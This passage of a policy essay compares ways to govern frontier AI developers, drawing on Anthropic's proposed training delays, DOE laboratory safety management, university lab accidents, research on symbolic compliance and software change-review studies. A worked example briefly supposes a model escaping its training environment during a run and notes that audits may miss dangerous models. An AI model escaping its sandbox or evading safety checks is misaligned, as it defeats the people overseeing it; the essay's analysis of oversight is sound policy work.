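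Amodei thinks a common rule matters because a single defector can endanger the public even if every other company is careful (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A common rule also keeps careful companies from losing ground for being careful. In September, Sacks asked why the companies need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't, and Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. But its own wait, which Amodei calls an experiment, is 14 days, while the company thinks 60 to 90 days would be right for everyone. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition constrains it.

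Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial," since the leading US developers are seldom more than a few months apart. For a developer with a three-month lead, even a six-week delay gives up almost half of it.

The legal wait might slow companies less than it first appears. Researchers could go on using older models, and under Anthropic's own version they can use the new one for safety and security work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a company lost all of that help for 90 days, it would end up about 45 days behind. In practice it would lose only the extra help that the newest model gives over the previous one, so the delay should be shorter, though it would recur with each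 big advance. The wait would probably slow the leader most, since the leader usually has the significantly better model. This is another reason to doubt that the proposal is mainly a way to protect Anthropic's lead.

A universal rule would not answer the other objections. It would not reduce fixed costs, and it would at first worsen the shortage of experts, because every frontier developer would need embedded evaluators and licensed testers at the same time. It also would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes slowing them by other means, including tighter controls on chip exports and better protection of American model weights. He estimates that the US lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so repeated waits would be safe only if those measures worked.

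Support for the general idea goes well beyond Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders say laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants an international agreement on pacing, suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Mowshowitz, who thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, agrees with Amodei that federal law should not stop states from going further.

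Congress would still have to pass the law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that some Republicans would work with Democrats on AI safety.

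## The case for copying research laboratories instead

People who would rather copy research laboratories think both the supporters and the critics of bank-style governance are wrong to compare AI developers to banks. A developer has to discover a new model's abilities by testing, which makes it more like a chemist making a new compound than a bank making another loan. Chemists, biologists and nuclear physicists have worked under safety rules for decades, and those rules mostly apply to one piece of work at a time, before it starts.

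Research laboratories operate under substantial oversight. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California that belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE), describes the department to its managers as "both landlord and regulator," with a high degree of oversight and little tolerance for risk. The laboratory model is attractive to an AI developer because the scientists who understand an experiment do most of the safety analysis themselves. A developer that can't find 500 people to challenge its researchers could still make those researchers think harder about safety before they begin an experiment.

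### Integrated Safety Management

The DOE has 17 national laboratories, where people work with plutonium, explosives, lasers and dangerous chemicals. Contractors run nearly all of them. DOE's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011) sets out five steps for any work that could harm workers, the public or the environment:

1. Define the work. Managers turn a goal into specific tasks and assign people and money to them.
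2. Analyze the hazards. The team identifies what could go wrong and sorts the dangers into categories.
3. Set controls. The team agrees on which standards apply, chooses ways to prevent or limit harm, and fixes a "safety envelope," the conditions within which the work must stay.
4. Work within the controls, after confirming that everything is ready.
5. Feed back what the team has learned into the next round of planning.

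Replacing a light fitting and machining plutonium go through the same five steps, but the effort is supposed to match the danger. Groups can also use their own methods. At Jefferson Lab, an accelerator laboratory in Virginia, different departments plan work with different tools and terminology, but every process covers all five steps.

The managers who run the work are responsible for the result, though a safety office can advise them and inspect what they do. The DOE expects these managers to be technically qualified. In the three lines model, they would be the first line.

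The system grew partly out of frustration with paperwork. In 1990 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal body that advises the DOE on its weapons facilities, asked the department to determine which safety standards applied at certain sites and whether contractors were following them. The DOE then made contractors justify in writing every claim that a requirement didn't apply to them. The board acknowledged in *Safety Management* (1995), better known as Recommendation 95-2, that this had reportedly taken more effort than it merited.

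The board proposed a simpler process in which the contractor, who knows the work, would draft a safety plan with as much detail as the risk called for. Once the DOE approved the plan, it would become part of the contract. The board also warned that the DOE might not have enough qualified reviewers and would need to acquire them. A government that wanted to review AI training plans would have the same shortage, and probably a worse one.

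The DOE produced an implementation plan in April 1996, according to DOE records, but the board kept the recommendation open until November 2006. In its closing letter, DNFSB (2006) pointed to new measures to "reinvigorate" Integrated Safety Management, which suggests that the system had weakened somewhat within a decade.

### One training run in five steps

A developer might plan to spend 90 days training a model to write software and operate computers on its own. To define the work, the research lead would write down how much computing power the run will use, what data and tools the model will get, who may use unfinished versions, and what the finished model is for. "Train a better coding model" would be too vague, because every later step depends on these details.

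The team then lists the ways the run could cause harm. The model might become good enough at breaking into computers to be useful to criminals. Someone might steal the weights. While practicing on software tasks, the model might get out of its test environment and interfere with a stranger's system. The theft or the escape could happen before the company releases anything, so the analysis has to cover the 90 days of training as well as the launch.

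For controls, the team disconnects the training environment from the internet, gives only 30 named people access to the weights, and agrees to test the model every ten days on a set of difficult hacking tasks. If the model solves more than 20% of them, training will stop until the company has better security. Before the run begins, someone from outside the team checks that the environment is disconnected.

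On day 40 the model solves 12% of the tasks, and on day 50 it solves 24%. The research lead stops the run for six days while engineers strengthen the security, and the team writes a new limit for the rest of the run. On day 65 an engineer suggests giving the model a web browser, which would probably make it more useful. The plan doesn't cover a browser, so the team has to define and analyze that change before making it, however small it looks. When the run ends, the team records that the hacking score doubled in ten days and schedules a test every five days in the next plan.

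None of this needs a chief risk officer or a quarterly report, and most of it is work that good researchers would want to do anyway. But the hazard analysis is much weaker than it would be at a nuclear site. A physicist can calculate how many pieces of plutonium are too many to put on one table, but nobody can reliably calculate in advance what a model will be able to do on day 50. The plan therefore relies heavily on testing during the run.

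The decision to stop is also hard to rely on. Six idle days on a large cluster of chips are expensive, and the person who has to order the pause is the one who most wants the model finished. The DOE can enforce its contract with the organization that runs a national laboratory, but no outside party can enforce a promise that an AI developer has made only to itself.

### Why laboratories got their own chemical rule

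The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, reached a similar view of laboratories in 1990. Until then it had controlled dangerous chemicals through exposure limits and detailed standards for particular substances. That worked well in factories, where workers use large quantities of the same chemicals in repetitive processes. Laboratory workers use small amounts of many chemicals and often change how they use them, so detailed procedures for a single chemical aren't much help.

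OSHA therefore kept the exposure limits but let each employer decide how to stay below them. *Occupational Exposures to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories* (1990) gave employers until January 31, 1991 to write a "chemical hygiene plan" and start carrying it out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the plan must list which procedures need prior approval. It must also name the people responsible, including a chemical hygiene officer with suitable training or experience. The employer must review the plan at least once a year.

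AI safety frameworks are a lot like chemical hygiene plans. The developer, like the laboratory, writes its own plan, describes its safeguards and updates them as the work changes. The big difference is that OSHA set exposure limits and left laboratories to choose only how to meet them. No US regulator has set a comparable limit for AI, so a developer chooses both how much danger is acceptable and how to stay below that level.

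### Biosafety committees and levels

Biologists added committee approval, which chemists mostly lacked. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year. Institutions that take NIH money for this kind of research must have an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, including at least two from outside. Scientists need the committee's approval before starting riskier experiments. For some safer ones, they can notify the committee as they begin.

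Biologists also sort their work into four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, which researchers can handle on an ordinary laboratory bench. Level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola, and researchers may wear full-body suits with their own air supply. Each level specifies practices, equipment and building features, so a scientist who knows the level also knows most of the precautions.

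AI developers imitated this scheme. Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels" loosely modeled on the biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Basing duties on the hazard rather than the size of the company is sensible. But a biologist usually knows which virus is in a vial before opening it, whereas a developer can't be certain of a model's level until after building it. By then, the weights may be protected only by security designed for a weaker model.

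Research laboratories' use of outside members is harder to copy. The White House accord calls for an independent board committee and an outside auditor, but neither has to approve an experiment before it starts.

### Where laboratories have failed

Scientists who analyze their own hazards sometimes do it badly. On December 29, 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing up tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire in air, when the syringe came apart. The liquid ignited, and the fire spread to her clothes. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, and she died 18 days later. University inspectors had found people working in the laboratory without lab coats that October. State regulators fined UCLA about $32,000. Prosecutors brought felony charges against the university's governing board and the professor who ran the laboratory,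 and settled both cases without a conviction.

A year after the UCLA fire, a compound exploded at Texas Tech University. A graduate student lost three fingers and suffered burns and an eye injury. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but can't punish anyone, traced the causes in unusual detail in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*.

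The student was making new explosive compounds for a project funded by the Department of Homeland Security. The professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch, but they had told only some of the students, and only verbally. None of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. Two of them wanted a single batch large enough for all their tests, so they made about 10 grams, 100 times the limit. They didn't ask the professors, and no written rule required them to. They had found that small amounts wouldn't explode when wet and assumed a large amount wouldn't either. AI researchers make a similar assumption whenever they expect safeguards that worked on a small model to work on a much bigger one.

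The laboratory had a warning roughly three years earlier, when a student in the same research groups mixed up units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor noticed at a group meeting and divided the material into safer quantities. The student who was later injured saw this happen, but nobody reported it outside the groups or wrote down the lesson.

Texas Tech had modeled its chemical hygiene plan on the OSHA standard, which deals mainly with chemicals that poison people and has little on chemicals that explode. As a result, the plan's requirements for written procedures and prior approval didn't extend to explosives. The research agreements also required committees to approve work with human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA, but not the making of explosives. The professors knew about the plan but hadn't read all of it.

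The university's safety inspectors often found violations in the 118 chemistry laboratories. They reported them to the professor and the head of department, who often did nothing. The inspectors had no authority to close a laboratory. They worked under the vice president for administration and finance, who had no power over professors, and some professors saw their reports as "building a case." The CSB described the department as a set of "fiefdoms" whose heads did more or less as they liked.

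After the accident, the university moved the safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research money. The biosafety committee began reviewing work with explosives, and Homeland Security added safety conditions to its grants. An expert board recommended a limit of 500 milligrams for all the universities in the program, because an explosion of that size could injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors chose 50 milligrams and wrote it down, so they were evidently able to set a strict limit once they had seen what happened without one.

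Neither university used Integrated Safety Management, so its supporters could argue that these cases show the need for it. But Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons in New Mexico, did use it and twice had to halt much of its work. In July 2004 the director suspended nearly all operations after two classified computer disks appeared to be missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. Low-risk work resumed fairly soon, but some of the riskiest work didn't restart until early 2005. The Government Accountability Office found the total cost uncertain, with estimates from about $120 million to about $370 million.

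In June 2013 another director halted most work in the laboratory's plutonium building because of concerns about criticality safety, which means keeping pieces of plutonium far enough apart that they can't start a chain reaction. Two years earlier, technicians had broken the spacing rules by lining up plutonium rods for a photograph. The laboratory was also short of criticality specialists. It brought the work back in stages, which took more than three years.

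In the plutonium case, the hazard was well understood and the controls existed, but the laboratory failed to keep people within them or act quickly on the warning. When managers lose confidence in those everyday steps, they have little choice but to stop everything, which is far more disruptive than stopping one experiment. By comparison, Anthropic delayed its next training run by a matter of weeks.

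### Winning over independent scientists

Texas Tech's inspectors might have achieved more with the power to close a laboratory, but *Governing the Gap* (2011), by Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey, suggests that such power isn't enough. They spent several years observing a large American research university as it built a new safety management system. The professors there were used to running their own laboratories and paid little attention to the safety office.

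The staff who got the best results accepted that practice would never match the rules perfectly. They visited laboratories, asked open-ended questions about how people worked, heard from students and technicians as well as professors, and arranged practical fixes. If students keep propping open a fire door, for example, a safety coordinator might discover that they are carrying samples with both hands and find them a cart. This approach, which Huising and Silbey call "relational regulation," keeps behavior close to the rules.

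Huising's later research supports the same conclusion. *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) compared two groups of safety professionals and found that those who kept doing menial jobs in the laboratories won more cooperation than those who handed them to others. Doing this work gave the first group a reason to be in the laboratories and let them see what was going on there.

An AI developer could apply this by placing safety staff inside its research teams, where they would hear about a change of plan the day someone suggests it. A bank supervisor would worry that staff so close to the researchers would soon think like them. The worry is fair, and the fieldwork doesn't settle it, because Huising and Silbey studied how staff win cooperation, not whether accidents became rarer. But Texas Tech's inspectors worked at a distance from the professors and had little effect on them. Embedded staff would still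 need someone senior to call when persuasion fails.

### Experiments that go on sale

The laboratory comparison is weakest when a model is released. OSHA's rule covers work on a "laboratory scale," with containers that one person can easily and safely handle, and it excludes production processes and workplaces that make commercial quantities. A chemist who discovers a useful compound passes it to a factory, which has to follow the factory rules. At an AI developer, the experiment and the product are the same set of weights. A model that a dozen researchers are testing on Monday may have millions of users by Friday. Those users will try things the researchers never thought of, so a hazard analysis of the training run can't replace an assessment of the release.

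AI development also differs from laboratory research in who bears the risk. Sangji and the Texas Tech student were handling the chemicals that hurt them, and most laboratory researchers have a strong personal reason to avoid accidents. That evidently wasn't enough, but AI researchers don't have even that incentive, because a dangerous model is much more likely to harm strangers. Funders behave differently too. After the Texas Tech explosion, the universities in the program stopped their work with explosives for about four to ten months, and the government agency funding it tightened its conditions, whereas an AI developer's investors would probably have pressed for work to resume.

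Laboratories also seldom race rivals to market. The DOE's recent experience suggests what can happen when they do. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the department to approve at least three experimental nuclear reactors, with the goal that all three would sustain a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. Private companies would build them under the DOE's own rules, outside the usual licensing by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Over the following fall and winter, the department rewrote those rules and shared them with the companies but not the public, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026).

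NPR obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and found that the department had cut over 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original length. The department replaced seven security directives totaling more than 500 pages with one 23-page order. It removed the requirement to put a named engineer in charge of understanding each critical safety system, which it called an "unnecessary burden." It also dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable," even below the legal limit. NPR (2026) reported in February that the department had published the new rules a month after NPR revealed them.

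Some of these changes have serious defenders. The radiation principle assumes that any exposure carries some risk. Critics quoted in E&E News' *DOE kills radiation safety standard* say the principle is burdensome and has no real safety benefit, and Kathryn Huff, who ran the DOE's nuclear energy office until 2024, told NPR that people often apply it too strictly. The department can also make some decisions quickly without lowering a standard. DOE policy on authorizing reactors gives officials 14 days to rule on a proposed departure from the main technical standard.

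But shorter rules may not even save time. Christopher Hanson, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told NPR that detailed requirements had shown companies how to comply, and that compliance becomes less clear without them. An AI developer that wants a very short safety plan may have the same problem, with each team having to argue about what the plan means.

DOE extended its revisions to the national laboratories in August 2026. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (DOE, 2026) cites three decades of recommendations from Congress, government auditors and others who found the department's directives needlessly complex. DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of which were in Berkeley Lab's contract. In *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), Berkeley Lab assures staff that the changes do not weaken Integrated Safety Management.

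On paper, that seems right. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, a list of the DOE orders that bind a physics laboratory near Chicago, still includes the order on Integrated Safety Management. But several other orders came off the list on August 18, including one that DNFSB (2026) titles "differing professional opinions," which dealt with technical disagreements about safety. Its removal from one contract doesn't prove that the DOE has abolished the procedure, which may have been moved elsewhere. But if a laboratory's scientists judge their own hazards, a scientist who thinks a judgment is wrong needs some way to say so.

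## The case that formal structures become symbolic

Before the explosion at Texas Tech, the university had a chemical hygiene plan and safety inspectors, but its professors hadn't read the whole plan and often ignored the inspectors' reports. Sceptics of formal risk governance expect a similar result, which they call symbolic compliance or governance theater, wherever outsiders press an organization to look responsible. If they are right, it hardly matters whether AI developers copy the risk governance of banks or of laboratories.

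### Structures that nobody uses

The theory behind this charge comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which tried to explain why organizations have so many formal offices and procedures when researchers kept finding that people didn't follow them. Meyer and Rowan argued that an organization needs legitimacy as well as efficiency. Investors, courts and governments expect a respectable company to have certain departments, and a company without them looks negligent, so companies create them whether or not they help with the work. A No Smoking sign helps protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Similarly, a company may employ economists whose forecasts nobody reads, because the forecasts reassure investors and help managers show they were prudent if a plan fails.

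Formal structure eventually interferes with the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organizations respond by keeping the structure but separating it from daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. This avoids both the loss of legitimacy that would come from abandoning the structure and the loss of efficiency that would come from enforcing it. Managers leave the details to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting figures that would show whether the structure works. Outsiders often go along with this because accepting a credential is easier than inspecting the work behind it.

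Decoupling is most likely where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car and find it defective, but they can't easily do the same with a high school graduate. An AI model is a bit like both, because a customer can tell in an afternoon whether it writes good code but not whether its safeguards would stop a determined bioterrorist. A developer might therefore manage its models' coding ability very closely while its safety procedures remain largely ceremonial.

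Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory without testing it, and they took no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall. They thought employees who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. That is more reassuring in a school, where teachers see problems every day, than in a company guarding against a disaster that has never happened.

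### Vague laws and trusting judges

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, applied these ideas to employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarizes Edelman's 1992 article. Employers created equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. The law didn't specifically require any of these, and many of the offices had no authority to change what managers did. But as more employers adopted these structures, lawyers and then judges came to treat them as evidence of compliance, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard that courts applied to them.

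Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how often judges relied on an employer's policy or procedure without seriously asking whether it worked. Trained law students reviewed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. District court judges deferred to employers in this way in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

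In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a woman sued over harassment by her immediate supervisor. Her employer's complaint procedure required her to complain first to that same supervisor and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged this but still ruled for the employer, on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do."

The estimates by Krieger and colleagues imply that each structure a judge accepted without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, which would reduce an even chance to about one in four. A structure the judge had examined and found adequate lowered the odds only slightly more. These are correlations, and some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the structure afterwards. But the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to side with employees more often, so such reasoning after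 the fact probably doesn't explain all of it.

Using the same opinions, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues had already found in *When organizations rule* (2011) that judges were most likely to defer when ruling on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives. This is worrying for AI because a court or regulator can't easily observe the technical work it would have to judge.

### Lower liability without less misconduct

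US law sometimes rewards symbolic structures directly. In environmental, securities and several other areas of law, a company can reduce its liability by showing that it had an "effective" compliance program. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, a program may count as effective even though it failed to prevent the offense. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec objected in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that there was little evidence such programs reduce misconduct. Companies can easily imitate the outward signs of a good program, and courts have trouble telling the difference.

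Suppose an illegal scheme would earn a company $30 million. The company has a 25% chance of being caught and fined $160 million, an expected cost of $40 million, so the scheme isn't worth it. Now suppose the company can halve the fine by spending $2 million on a compliance program that changes nobody's behavior. The expected cost, including the program, falls to $22 million, so the scheme becomes profitable and the program has made misconduct more likely.

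Honest companies lose too, because they have to buy the same program to avoid harsh treatment when an employee eventually breaks a rule. Krawiec accepts that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations and that some use compliance programs to do so, but objects to giving legal credit for the structure itself. A law that used the White House accord to protect companies from lawsuits would repeat this mistake, while Amodei's proposed federal law would avoid it by leaving compliant developers open to lawsuits.

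### Policies that miss their goal

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, distinguishes two ways a policy can fail. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy thoroughly, but the policy does little to advance its goal.

Share buybacks are an example of a policy that some companies announced but didn't carry out. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large US companies were under pressure to show that they controlled their executives. Many announced plans to buy back their own shares, which would return spare cash to investors instead of leaving it for executives to spend. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* followed such plans over six years. Some companies bought the shares, while at others the plan stayed largely symbolic,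 especially where the chief executive had more power over the board.

Diversity training shows how employers can carry out a policy that still misses its goal. Many employers held the sessions, but research that Krieger and colleagues cite found that the training did little to improve the position of women and minorities. An auditor could have caught the missing buybacks by counting shares, but checking attendance at the training would not have revealed that it had little effect.

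Auditing can make this second problem worse. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors drift toward checking whatever can be audited. They can rarely judge directly whether a hospital gives good care, so they check whether it has a system for monitoring care and records to prove it. The hospital then works on producing good records. At an AI developer, an auditor could easily confirm that staff ran all twelve tests in the safety framework and that the right executive signed the results. It is far harder to find out whether the tests would catch a dangerous model, and an auditor with three weeks and a checklist may not do so.

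Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming the more common of the two, because outsiders increasingly demand proof that organizations carry out their policies. They expected it to produce ever more complicated internal structures and constant reform, and to divert resources from the organization's main goals. If a developer has six safety committees and rewrites its framework every year, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it is learning quickly or has this problem.

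### Why AI developers may be especially exposed

AI developers face almost all the conditions that make symbolic structures likely. Their duties are vague; for example, the White House accord does not define an auditor's independence, much as the Civil Rights Act did not define discrimination. Each company will have to decide what independence means, and the definition most of them choose may look correct by the time Congress or a court considers it.

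Investors, business customers and the government also all want reassurance that the models are safe, and few of them want the next model to arrive late. Announcing a new risk committee gives them some reassurance before the committee has met.

The goal is also hard to measure. If nobody uses a model to make a pathogen this year, the safeguards may have worked, or perhaps nobody capable tried. A bank whose risk function is only symbolic will probably find that out in the next recession, when its loans go bad. An AI developer could go years without learning that its safeguards were useless, until a catastrophe revealed it.

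Formal structures can become symbolic without anyone acting in bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that gaps between policy and practice could be intentional or could emerge when parts of a company responded without coordination. Poor coordination seems at least as likely as deceit in a company where most people joined in the past three years. A policy might require approval from the head of a team that no longer exists, and the new engineers might never have heard of the policy.

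### How an empty structure can gain force

The sceptics' own evidence shows that symbolic compliance isn't inevitable. Krieger and colleagues note that some employers agreed with the government on goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and these agreements increased the number of female and minority managers. The agreements had a measurable target and an outside body that would hold the employer to it. The White House accord has neither, and this evidence is a reason to add both.

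Even a policy that a company adopts for show can be used against it. A woman sued Mississippi Power & Light for denying her a promotion, and the company cited its rule against employing relatives. In 1986, the court found that the company hadn't applied the rule to many men whose wives worked there, and that her promotion wouldn't have broken it anyway, and ruled in her favor. Journalists and employees can use a published safety framework in the same way, by comparing what the company promised with what it did.

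Sociologists call bringing practice back into line with policy "recoupling." Tim Hallett's study *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes a case at an urban elementary school. Teachers there had worked largely as they liked, whatever the official policy on accountability. Then a new principal, under pressure from the local school council, began holding them to it. Practice came to follow the policy, but the school went through a period of turmoil.

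The organizational researcher András Tilcsik found a more gradual way for symbolic policies to become practice, summarized in *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation* (de Bree and Stoopendaal, 2018). An organization adopts a policy for show and hires people with the skills to run it, such as compliance officers. These employees believe in the policy and eventually persuade their colleagues, and the organization starts to follow it. If an AI developer hired 40 risk managers to please the White House, some of them might be running important departments a few years later.

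Regulators may be able to speed this up. In 2011 the Dutch health inspectorate began a one-year experiment in which it examined how care organizations made sure their own care was safe, instead of scoring them on indicators. De Bree and Stoopendaal, who observed the project, report that inspectors could identify several kinds of decoupling and that there were signs of recoupling afterwards. But the inspectorate had invited organizations to take part, so the participants may have been unusually willing to improve.

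Recoupling is also unreliable. De Bree and Stoopendaal cite other research in which teachers under pressure learned to game the system. Recoupling can take years, during which an AI developer might release dozens of models. In the meantime, an empty structure may be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise have asked questions. Whether the structure does more good than harm probably depends on how often someone with access checks that practice matches it.

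### Signs of a working structure

Someone who does look can check four things:

1. **Budget.** The risk function should have its own money and staff, and the executives whose models it reviews shouldn't control either. At an AI developer, the budget has to include computing power. A team that must borrow chips from the product group can find its tests postponed without anyone ever refusing them.
2. **Access to information.** Reviewers should be able to see unfinished models, internal uses of those models and incident reports without asking permission from the team under review. If they learn about a new model from the launch announcement, the structure isn't working.
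3. **Power to delay.** A written rule should name the person who can hold back a release and the person who can overrule them. The board should hear about every overruling.
4. **A record of having used that power.** There should be dated cases in which a reviewer's objection made the company postpone, change or cancel something.

The record is the hardest of these to fake, but it needs careful reading. If reviewers approved fifty releases in a row, they may be approving whatever they are given, or the engineers may have learned to fix problems before asking for approval. Drafts and test results from before the approval would help show which. A delay that the chief executive ordered, such as Anthropic's six-week wait before training its next model, shows that the company is willing to stop, but not that a reviewer could have made it stop. The later careers of people who objected would also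 be useful evidence.

These four signs are much better at exposing a policy that nobody carries out than one that is carried out but misses its goal. A well-funded team with full access could delay three releases a year over tests that have little to do with the real danger. Detecting this requires attacking the safeguards directly, for example by paying outside experts to try to get help from a model that it is supposed to refuse, after it has passed every test.

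## Whether review slows releases and makes them safer

Opponents of formal risk governance say that review slows releases, and supporters say that it makes them safer. Software engineers, who have to decide how much checking each change to a program needs, have argued about both claims for decades and collected a good deal of data. Most of the data suggests that quick checks by colleagues and machines work at least as well as approval by a committee, but nearly all of it concerns failures that a company can see and undo.

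### Small changes and slow committees

Many software companies practice continuous delivery, which means releasing small, automatically tested changes often instead of large ones rarely. An engineer changing how a banking app displays a balance might write 30 lines of code. A colleague reads them, and a computer runs a few thousand tests in several minutes. The company then gives the new version to 1% of customers and watches for errors. If something breaks, the engineer switches back to the old version; otherwise, everyone has the new one by the afternoon.

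A change advisory board is a committee outside the development team that approves changes before release. It suits a company that releases software four times a year. But a team that makes ten changes a day and waits for a monthly meeting will bring about 200 of them at once. In a four-hour meeting, the board could spend little more than a minute on each. If the combined release fails, engineers have to search 200 changes for the cause instead of checking one.

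DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that reviewers who are far from the work may not understand what a change will do. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research program that surveys software professionals about how they work. Many regulated companies must have someone other than the author approve each change, but a colleague can do that while the work is still going on. DORA would keep the review board for coordinating teams and for bigger decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner.

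### A million changes at British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has some of the best data on whether change boards work. For its 2021 review "Implementing Technology Change," it analyzed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019, sent questionnaires, and held workshops.

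Only 1.6% of the changes led to an incident, and 14% of those incidents affected customers, according to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*. But failed changes caused 24% of the high-severity customer-facing incidents, compared with 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

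Change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Major changes failed 3.8% of the time, more than twice the overall rate. So the boards probably approved many changes that later failed.

The boards may still have been useful. The changes they rejected may have been the worst ones, and nobody can know how those would have turned out. Engineers may also prepare more carefully when they expect questions. The FCA suggested that the boards worked less like inspectors than like "flight control," keeping track of which changes were going out and when.

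Emergency changes raise further doubts about how much approval helps. Firms often make these changes without the usual checks, yet only 1.5% failed. The FCA wasn't sure why, but suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that a failed fix might not count as a new incident because one is already open.

In Out-Law's totals, major changes caused about 2,600 of the roughly 13,800 incidents. About four in five incidents therefore came from changes that nobody had classed as major, so a company that reviews only the changes it considers risky could miss most of the changes that cause incidents.

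Firms that made small, frequent releases had higher success rates, but they also differed from the others in several ways. Simmons & Simmons report that 78% of firms that released at least once a week had mostly or fully automated the process. Firms that relied heavily on old systems had more failures. A bank that runs on 30-year-old software won't become safer just by releasing every day, and replacing the software is risky too. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) notes that several well-publicized incidents happened while firms were trying to replace old systems.

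Firms whose arrangements for governing change were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. This may simply be because well-run firms set up such arrangements earlier. Still, AI developers forming internal control teams in December 2026 probably shouldn't expect much from them for a while.

### Fast teams and reliable teams

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) asked almost 1,000 people in many industries how their organizations release software. It sorted them into four groups by how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from a failure, and what share of changes cause one. The best group released several times a day, while the worst released between once a month and once every six months. The best group's changes also caused failures less often, typically 0–15% of the time, compared with 46–60%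 in the worst group.

Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the worst group if their organization required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes. Two of the four measures are about speed, and waiting for a board makes a team slower, so the result for failures alone is more useful. DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with a lower failure rate. It did find support for the idea that more approvals lead to larger, rarer releases, and so to more failures. In one sentence, DORA describes earlier research as finding heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates," which would mean fewer failures. This is probably a slip, since the rest of the passage suggests the opposite.

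The survey can't show that boards cause failures. Organizations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, as DORA itself observes, so the failures may have led to the boards. The survey also found no evidence that boards help, but that doesn't prove they have no benefit. I would put more trust in its more modest finding that people who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best group. An AI developer could make its approval process clear under any system of review, including a strict one.

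The 2025 survey in the series, of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, dealt mainly with AI coding tools. Greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but less stable software. This matters for a developer whose own models write much of its code, because models can produce changes faster than colleagues can read them. An engineer with too many changes to approve may review them no better than a board would.

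### Failures that nobody can undo

These studies mostly count failures, regardless of severity. An update that slows a shopping site for ten minutes and one that bankrupts the company each count as one failed change. A team could halve its failure rate and still become more dangerous if its remaining failures were much worse.

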